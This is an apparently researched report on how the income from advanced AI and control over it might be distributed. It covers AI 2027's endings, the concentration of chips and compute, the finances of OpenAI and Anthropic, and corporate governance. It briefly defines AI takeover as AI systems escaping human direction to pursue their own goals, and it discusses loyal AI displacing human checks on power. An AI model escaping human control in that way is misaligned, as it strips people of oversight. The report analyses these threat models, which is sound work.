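# Who would gain from advanced AI and who would control it, in hopeful and catastrophic scenarios

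## Income and control as two separate questions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the milder one, a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) helps end poverty. A committee of ten to twenty American technology executives and government officials, including the President, controls the AIs.

Whether people have enough to live on is a separate question from whether they have any say over the AIs, and in that ending the two questions have different answers. The distribution of income concerns who receives the wages, profits and public payments from production with AI. The distribution of control concerns who decides how AI is built, what instructions it follows and who may use it. Control here means control by people or institutions. When AI systems escape human direction and pursue their own goals, this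 is usually called AI takeover.

Surveys and company statements often treat income and control as one question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. One item combined the centralisation of power with the unfair distribution of benefits. The panel put it among the five most severe and gave it more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions in place. Catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or the global collapse of democratic norms. These figures are averages of personal estimates, and the wording makes them even harder to interpret, because an expert who feared a handful of enormously rich shareholders would have rated the same item as one who feared a dictatorship. A separate item on inequality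 and unemployment also passed 10%, which suggests that the panel worried about income too, but the ratings do not cleanly separate the two fears.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found the same confusion in how companies talk about "democratising" the technology. The term covers at least four aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing its profits, and giving the public a part in governing it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a few companies on the American West Coast. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said the benefits should reach as many people as possible. Both men speak for companies with a stake in the matter, and both remarks leave open who would make the decisions.

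The aims can also conflict. If the public wants access to a dangerous model restricted, respecting that wish gives more people a say over the model but lets fewer people use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that a malicious user could use to design toxins. A few licensed researchers could run the tool while the medicines went to anyone who needed them. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance has the main role, because people settle the trade-offs among the other three aims through it.

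### Four combinations

Income is broad when nearly everyone benefits substantially from what AI produces, and narrow when most people get little. Control is broad when many people can change decisions about AI through institutions accountable to them, and narrow when a few can decide without the rest. Together, these distinctions give four combinations. The examples are illustrations, except for the *AI 2027* ending.

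| | Broad control | Narrow control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad income | An elected legislature sets the rules for AI, and a public fund pays every citizen from the profits. | The committee ending of *AI 2027*. |
| Narrow income | An elected legislature sets the rules for AI, but shareholders keep nearly all the profits. | One company owns the systems that everybody depends on, keeps the gains and dictates terms to governments. |

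Real cases are harder to place than the table suggests, partly because "broad income" can mean either that everyone has enough or that income is evenly shared. In the *AI 2027* ending, everyone has enough, yet inequality of wealth soars and billionaires become trillionaires. Someone who cares about poverty and someone who cares about equality would judge that world differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

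Access is also easy to mistake for control. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market is structured. Such a company might have a billion users, but if it also sets the price, decides what the model will refuse and can cut off any customer, both income and control are concentrated.

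A society can move from one combination to another, because whoever has control can change who gets the income. Under narrow control, generous payments last only as long as the people in command want to keep paying or are forced to. At present, ordinary people have the leverage to force them. Stead and Hobbs list its sources: people's labour, buying power, military service and cooperation with government. If machines do the work, fight the wars and enforce the law, a person living on a basic income has very little left to withhold. *AI 2027* compares this to a poor country with giant oil fields, because nearly all public revenue would come from one source, the AI companies. A government in that position does not need its citizens' taxes and has less reason to fear a strike.

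Income can also change who has control, though probably more slowly. Owners who receive most of an economy's income can pay for campaigns and lobbyists, and Stead and Hobbs count corporate capture of governing bodies among the routes to political disempowerment. But wealth doesn't automatically bring control. In the *AI 2027* ending, the richest tycoons rank below the few people who command the AIs.

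Having the power to revise an arrangement does not mean that anyone will use it. *AI 2027*, for example, treats a committee that hands its power back to elected institutions as no less plausible than one that entrenches itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail. It adds that wide diffusion is not automatically safe either, since a society may be unable to monitor powerful capabilities that everybody holds.

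*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) questions whether income and control can be separated at all. It argues that distribution is part of the system of production and ownership from the start, rather than a correction that governments apply afterwards. Two countries could run identical machines and get different results because they differ in who owns the AI, who holds rights over data and who has bargaining power. This seems right, and it limits how useful the distinction is. Income and control are separate questions, but their answers depend on each other. A plan that promises payments without changing who owns and controls the AI leaves open how long the payments will last.

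### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AGI is enough to upset the distribution of income, since employers could use machines for work they now pay staff to do. Superintelligence makes it matter more who controls AI. In a strong version of this claim, the summary of *AI 2027* says that a person or small group with total control over superintelligent AIs could seize total power, then keep it without having to heed the law, the public or even former allies.

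Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A leading developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. Most leading developers keep their best models on servers they own or rent, so they can monitor how customers use the models and refuse service.

The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers produced by training, so that others can run and modify it. Publication is hard to undo. Seger and colleagues report that Meta tried to prevent misuse of its LLaMA model by offering the weights case by case to academic researchers and others, but somebody leaked them a week later and anyone could download them. Open weights therefore move some control away from the developer permanently. But others still need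 compute to run a large model, so control may pass to whoever owns the data centres.

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets, such as company shares, buildings and machines. The rest, the labour share, goes to people for their work. If an economy earns 100 and wages come to 60, the capital share is 40%. If machines took over so many tasks that wages fell to 20, the capital share would rise to 80%. The capital share does not measure how many people own the assets. Income would still be fairly equal at 80% if every citizen owned the same amount, but if a thousand people owned everything, everyone else would be living on the remaining 20.

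### How to measure concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page explains how to calculate it by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 on the index. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. In the four-firm market, the leader has 40% of sales but contributes more than half of the index. Four equal firms would score only 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so a market at 3,000 is about as concentrated as one with three and a third equal firms.

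American regulators currently treat a market as highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800. Five equal firms exceed that threshold, at 2,000, while six fall below it, at 1,667. Under *Guideline 1* of their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger of firms with shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab, so a merger of the two smallest firms in the four-firm example would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points.

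The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it in 2010, restored it in 2023, and kept it after the change of administration in 2025. In February 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff that the commission would keep using the 2023 guidelines until it adopts any revision, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still applies them. The presumption covers only mergers, so a developer that reaches half the market by building better models does not trigger it.

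The HHI leaves out much that matters to who controls AI. If ten developers each have a tenth of the market, the HHI is 1,000, far below the threshold. It is still 1,000 if all ten buy their chips from one manufacturer, even though that manufacturer could decide which of them gets to train its next model. This is a realistic worry, since Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% in the first quarter of 2026. The HHI also stays the same if the same few investors hold large stakes in all ten companies, even though the companies then have less reason to compete and the same people vote at every shareholders' meeting.

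An analyst can partly fill these gaps by calculating a separate index for chips and tracing who owns what. Political power is harder to measure. The market would still score 1,000 if a president could order all ten developers to follow the instructions of one office, while a single public utility under an elected council would score 10,000. Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They treat economic power as one form of it, alongside political, military and epistemic power (influence over what people know and believe). Market shares bear on economic power and are at best a clue to the other forms.

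### Forecasts, recommendations and illustrations

Writing about advanced AI mixes forecasts, recommendations and illustrations, and readers often mistake one for another. A forecast is what an author expects to happen, a recommendation is what an author wants people to do, and an illustration shows how something could happen, with no claim that it is likely. The case of the developer that gives wide access and keeps the gains is an illustration, because Stead and Hobbs attach no probability to it.

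*AI 2027* is explicitly a forecast, but its committee ending is a conditional one. The team first wrote the ending that seemed most plausible to them, in which the leading company races on. They then went back to the same branching point and worked out what would most likely leave humans in control, which led to the committee ending. They do not endorse many of the choices that lead to it. Rodriguez and Cox present the same team's later *AI 2040: Plan A* as what the team thinks should happen: a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, spreads the technology's power widely and keeps the process reversible.

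Forecasts, recommendations and illustrations are open to different objections. Events can refute a forecast, but not a recommendation that nobody followed. The useful objections to such a recommendation are that the measures would not work, that they would cost too much, or that no government would adopt them. An illustration fails if one of its steps could not happen.

### Three questions for every case

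Forecasts, recommendations and illustrations all describe some arrangement of income and control. Readers can ask of each one who is paid, who decides, and what could reverse the arrangement.

An account of who is paid should include where the money comes from, because wages, dividends and government payments depend on different people's consent. It should also include which countries the recipients live in. A tax on American AI companies raises revenue for the US Treasury, and a displaced worker in Manila would receive none of it unless Congress chose to send some abroad.

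Formal authority over AI can differ from practical control. A board may hold legal authority over a company whose staff would follow the chief executive, and a legislature may have the right to regulate systems that it does not understand. Practical control depends on who can stop a model's release or change its instructions in a dispute, and who can overrule that person.

Promises of shared wealth leave out the question about reversal more often than any other. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that power gained through AI would probably reinforce itself, because those who have it would use it to secure their position. Stead and Hobbs make this more specific by asking what has unseated the powerful in the past. Heads of state have needed generals and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders have needed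 boards and executives. Rival states and firms have overtaken complacent ones. Leaders have died, and values have shifted between generations. Loyal AI systems could replace the officials, a self-reinforcing lead in AI could shut out rivals, and values built into AI systems could outlast the people who chose them. One can assess any proposed arrangement by asking which of these checks would still work under it.

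## How concentrated chips, capital and leading models are

A leading AI model depends on a chain of suppliers. One company designs the chips, another manufactures them, a third usually owns the data centre where they run, and the developer trains the model and sells access to it. Chips are by far the most concentrated link, while the company with the leading model changes often.

### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips and has 83% of sales. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, is therefore at least 83² = 6,889 for AI chips. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

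Nvidia's share of the computing power already installed is smaller, because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. The research organisation Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given chip's top speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, and its other estimates imply a world total of about 20 million. That leaves at most four-fifths for Nvidia, and less once chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei are counted.

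The companies that design AI chips compete with each other but mostly share a manufacturer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the leading chips of Nvidia, Google and AMD, and TSMC depends on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's avoids Nvidia's prices but still relies on TSMC. China is a partial exception, because Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there after tighter export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales.

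Nvidia's four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected. Customers that large can bargain, and some can threaten to use their own chip designs.

### Data centres

Most of the biggest buyers are hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned roughly 25%.

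These shares set rough limits on the HHI for compute ownership. Google contributes 25² = 625. The other four companies hold 46% between them. If they held 11.5% each, they would add 4 × 11.5² = 529, for a total of 1,154. The most unequal split that leaves none of them larger than Google gives one company 25% and another 21%, for a total of 625 + 625 + 441 = 1,691. The remaining 29% adds little because many owners share it. So although five companies hold most AI compute, its ownership probably falls short of "highly concentrated" by the standard of American merger law.

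Ownership is an imperfect guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025.

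| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world total. The rest goes to other cloud customers and to uses such as choosing which ads people see on Facebook or Google. That leaves a lot of compute for potential rivals to rent, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world's stock of chips, and Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

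Compute is more concentrated by country than by company. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The cluster Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined. Italy, Australia and South Korea have no publicly known large sites in operation. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Smuggling may be substantial, but Epoch AI doubts that it reaches the millions of chips needed to raise that share much.

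Phillips-Robins and colleagues also built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre, which is large but no longer big enough for training the most advanced models. In the model, opening a year late costs an American site about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Chips account for most of the expense and cost about the same everywhere, so the main difference between sites is how soon they open. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, within 13 months, while a typical project in Germany takes an estimated 42. This favours companies that already have land, power connections and chip orders, because they open sooner and can use the earlier revenue and better models to pay for the next site.

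### Capital spending

The four biggest spenders plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, which covers warehouses and offices as well as AI. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collected their October guidance: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The four had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

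Few companies could match this, and even these four are straining. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting these results. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta are raising money by selling securities, and chipmakers including Nvidia are backing Meta's sale. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, plans to spend $278 billion on its Tennessee data centres in 2027.

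If the returns disappoint, some of these companies will have to cut back. That could make the industry less concentrated, because cheap second-hand computing capacity would help small developers. It could also make it more concentrated, if a crash left only two or three companies with enough cash to buy the others.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and are worth

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it had to publish a prospectus. American rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but the figures for part of a year usually are not. OpenAI is still private. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. It treats the accounts as press reports rather than regulatory filings. Most other figures for OpenAI come from unnamed sources or its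 executives.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion (audited) | $13.1 billion (audited, leaked) |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion (audited) | $20.9 billion (audited, leaked) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $16.9 billion (from the prospectus, unaudited) | $10 billion (press report) |
| Valuation, November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion in a private funding round |

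Anthropic's annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its third-quarter revenue is the $33.2 billion for the first nine months minus the $16.3 billion for the first six. The nine-month figure is from the updated filing, as reported by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The OpenAI figure for that quarter comes from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, not counting $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

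The $80.7 billion loss in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) is a misleading measure of how the business is doing. About $72.4 billion of it is a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because the company's convertible notes became more valuable as its valuation rose. Anthropic's operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

Companies also often quote annualised revenue, which is easy to confuse with revenue received. OpenAI's version adds active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. It was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report. Four quarters with the same revenue as the third would bring in only $40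 billion.

Valuations are even less certain, since they reflect what investors expect to earn over many years. Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4–1.5 trillion but settled for a lower figure, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed in a television interview. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, including staff options, at its offer price of $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50, fell below the offer price at one point, and by early December traded 45% above it.

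### Why costs favour a few firms

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion do. Serving it costs a little more with every answer, mostly for chip time. Imagine a developer that spends $2 billion on training and then $1 to serve each million tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) If it sells q units of a million tokens each, then:

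average cost = $2 billion ÷ q + $1

A firm that spends $2 billion on training and sells 4 billion units has a training cost of $0.50 a unit. With another $1 a unit in other costs, its average cost is $1.50. A firm with the same expenses that sells 400 million units has a training cost of $5 a unit and an average cost of $6. If both sell products of the same quality at $2 a unit, the larger firm makes a profit of $2 billion and the smaller one loses $1.6 billion.

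The number of firms that can survive depends on the size of the market relative to the cost of training. At a price of $1.50, each firm has to sell 4 billion units to break even, so a market of 8 billion units can support two firms and a market of 40 billion can support ten. If training costs rise faster than demand, the market can support fewer firms.

Anthropic's accounts are roughly consistent with this. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, compute costs grew far more slowly, and its operating loss fell from 184% of revenue to 4%. Cheaper serving and better prices could explain part of the improvement, so the accounts are only weak evidence about training costs.

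Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, give economic reasons why the market might concentrate. They find economies of scale in compute, data and talent. They also find economies of scope, because a single general model can write code, translate and answer customers' questions, which spreads its training cost over many products. A company that sells only translation has to recover its costs from translation alone.

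The market for AI models could tip, meaning that a small lead grows until rivals cannot catch up. Data feedback could cause this. A popular model gives its developer more evidence of what users want and where the model fails. The developer uses that evidence to improve the next version, which attracts more users. Search engines grew partly this way. The effect may be weaker for AI models, because many business customers forbid developers to train on their data, and developers can also buy or generate training material.

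AI that helps to build better AI would be a more powerful form of feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. A prospectus both promotes a company and lists its risks, so this shows what Anthropic is aiming for but not whether the plan will work.

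Korinek and Vipra's other main concern is vertical integration, where one company owns several steps of the supply chain. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, describes growing incentives for developers to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. Google already designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and uses them in its search engine. Such a company can keep scarce chips for its own developers or give its own model the best place in a product that billions of people use. Integration can also lower costs, since a firm that supplies itself doesn't pay a supplier's profit margin.

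### Evidence that the lead is contestable

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's was well ahead. OpenAI's sales jumped after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled when its next model, GPT-6.2, disappointed users. OpenAI's customers spent their money elsewhere even though the company had a famous product and a billion users.

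Technical leads have been short as well. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores on many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5 led the index in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it that November, and OpenAI led again in September 2026. Rotation among three or four companies is good evidence that no one company can hold the lead, though it is poor evidence that an outsider can take it. The best example of an outsider doing so comes from Korinek and Vipra's own paper, which describes a new entrant that reached the top in 17 months (see the wiki entry *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*).

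Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on its index. An earlier Epoch AI study, using different tests, had put the gap at about a year. Developers of open-weight models may tune them to do well on tests, so the gap in everyday work could be wider. Still, even a one-year gap limits what a leading developer can charge for a given level of capability, because a customer who can manage with last year's best can run an open-weight model on rented chips.

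The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. Its price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that such prices had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Customers' bills can still rise, because many customers move to the newest model and use more tokens each year.

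This is strong evidence against one developer keeping the whole market. But fast imitation also makes scale more valuable. Suppose the hypothetical developer above sells 4 billion units a year but has only three months before a rival matches its model and forces the price down to the cost of serving. It has to recover $2 billion from the 1 billion units it sells in those months, so its average cost rises from $1.50 to $3 per unit. A smaller firm would sell fewer units in that time and have even less chance of recovering the money.

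Price wars have a similar effect. Korinek and Vipra see signs of Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. In the example, the price falls to $1, so no firm recovers what it spent on training. Investors may cover the losses for years, but eventually some firms have to merge, give up, or find something that customers will pay extra for, so the market can end up with few sellers even if prices are low now.

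Experts are split on how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, surveyed more than 350 people for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, between April and June 2026. 46% expected that only a few actors would have this ability in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Few answered near the middle. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Most respondents were foreign-policy specialists in North America, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of what will happen.

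### Contested models, concentrated chips

Model developers can compete fiercely while one firm dominates further up the supply chain. Suppose five developers sell equally good models, so none can charge more than its costs without losing customers. All five need the same chips, which only one company supplies. If that company raises its price, all five have to pay, and none can undercut the others by buying elsewhere. Much of the profit therefore goes to the chip company, even though customers see five rivals and falling prices.

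The accounts show that AI developers spend much of their money on computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft. OpenAI has also committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at nearly $900 billion, although Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. The cloud companies pass much of their income on to chipmakers.

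Some of the money that developers pay their suppliers comes back as investment. Nvidia, TSMC, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Micron bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Google rents computing to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. These ties give suppliers a reason to keep several developers in business, but they also mean that apparent rivals share owners and depend on each other's success. Shareholdings alone do not determine who controls a company, because voting rights can differ from economic stakes.

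The chip market could open up too. Anthropic was planning to buy large numbers of Google's TPUs in 2026, which gives it an alternative to Nvidia. But designing a competitive chip takes years, far longer than a new AI developer needs to rent computing and start training, and new chip designers would still have to wait for capacity at TSMC's factories.

### How much of the value innovators keep

Even a company that dominates its market may keep only a small part of the value it creates. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (William Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

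Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. When an innovation makes production cheaper, an innovator with no competitors can keep its price the same and take the saving as profit. If rivals can copy the innovation, the price falls and buyers benefit. He therefore compared productivity growth with changes in prices and profits. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gains at first and judged that this extra profit shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. If future gains are discounted at 9% a year, for example, the innovator's share over the innovation's whole life is 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2%.

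AI models so far seem to fit this pattern well. Rivals catch up within months, and the price of any given capability falls steeply. If that continues, most of the benefit will go to the people and businesses that use AI.

The estimate may not apply unchanged to AI. It is an average over half a century and thousands of products, most of them easier to copy than a chip factory. It also assumes continued imitation, but a developer could stay ahead of imitators if its AI sped up its own research enough. Even a small percentage can be an enormous sum. OpenAI's and Anthropic's November valuations add up to $2.75 trillion. If that were 2.2% of the value of their innovations, the total would be $125 trillion, or about one year of the world's output. Investors could therefore pay these prices without believing that the two companies will keep most of AI's benefits.

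Nordhaus also measured only the extra profit from innovation, not ordinary returns on buildings, machines and chips. Innovators could therefore keep 2% of the value while owners of capital as a whole received a much larger share of income. Lower prices help people who have money to spend, and in the period he studied, most households got that money from wages. A worker who loses their wage because of AI may lose more than they gain from cheaper goods.

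## Who has the final say in the leading AI companies

In most American companies, shareholders elect the board in proportion to their shares, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX are exceptions because founders, a foundation or a trust can elect most of the board, however much others invest. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its November 2026 offer price. Their class of stock, however, ordinarily carries no votes.

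### Founders' votes at Google, Meta and SpaceX

Founders who control a company with a minority of its shares usually do so through a class of stock with extra votes. If a founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each and the public owns 90 shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 votes to the public's 90 and can choose every director while owning a tenth of the company.

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have a class of shares that carry ten votes each. According to the companies' 2025 filings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together own about 6% of Alphabet but have just over half the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 14% of Meta's shares but has about 61% of the votes. Zuckerberg's majority lets him replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him as Meta's chairman and chief executive. SpaceX concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public in June 2026, according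 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

None of the three has to pursue a public purpose beyond obeying the law. Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. It dropped that status in 2024, as CNBC later reported.

Other shareholders can complain but can't win a vote that the founder opposes. Activist shareholders spent years raising children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

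### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. The foundation has eight directors of its own, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

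At the restructuring, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, as The American Bazaar reported. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so these percentages have probably fallen. The foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. This gives the foundation more money for charity if OpenAI does well, but the foundation is also responsible for restraining the company, and it loses money when it does.

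OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't fix how much weight each should get, and it protects any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

Members of the public can't sue to enforce this duty. Shareholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of its shares were worth $25 billion at its November valuation. Since Anthropic went public, its shareholders have needed only $2 million worth.

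OpenAI made stronger promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices oversee charities and could have opposed the restructuring. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model. But a critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

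### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board already had the power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023. On November 17 of that year, four of its six directors used that power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. It offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The employees included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, still sits on the foundation's board with Altman.

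The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. However, the board gave employees almost no evidence for its accusation against Altman. A board that could document serious misconduct might keep enough staff to stay in office.

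### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic divides the final say between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have enough votes to choose the other three.

The trust's five seats are for people with no financial interest in the company. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust described a group of experts in AI and ethics. The four current trustees have other backgrounds, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026): Neil Shah runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a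 good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors.

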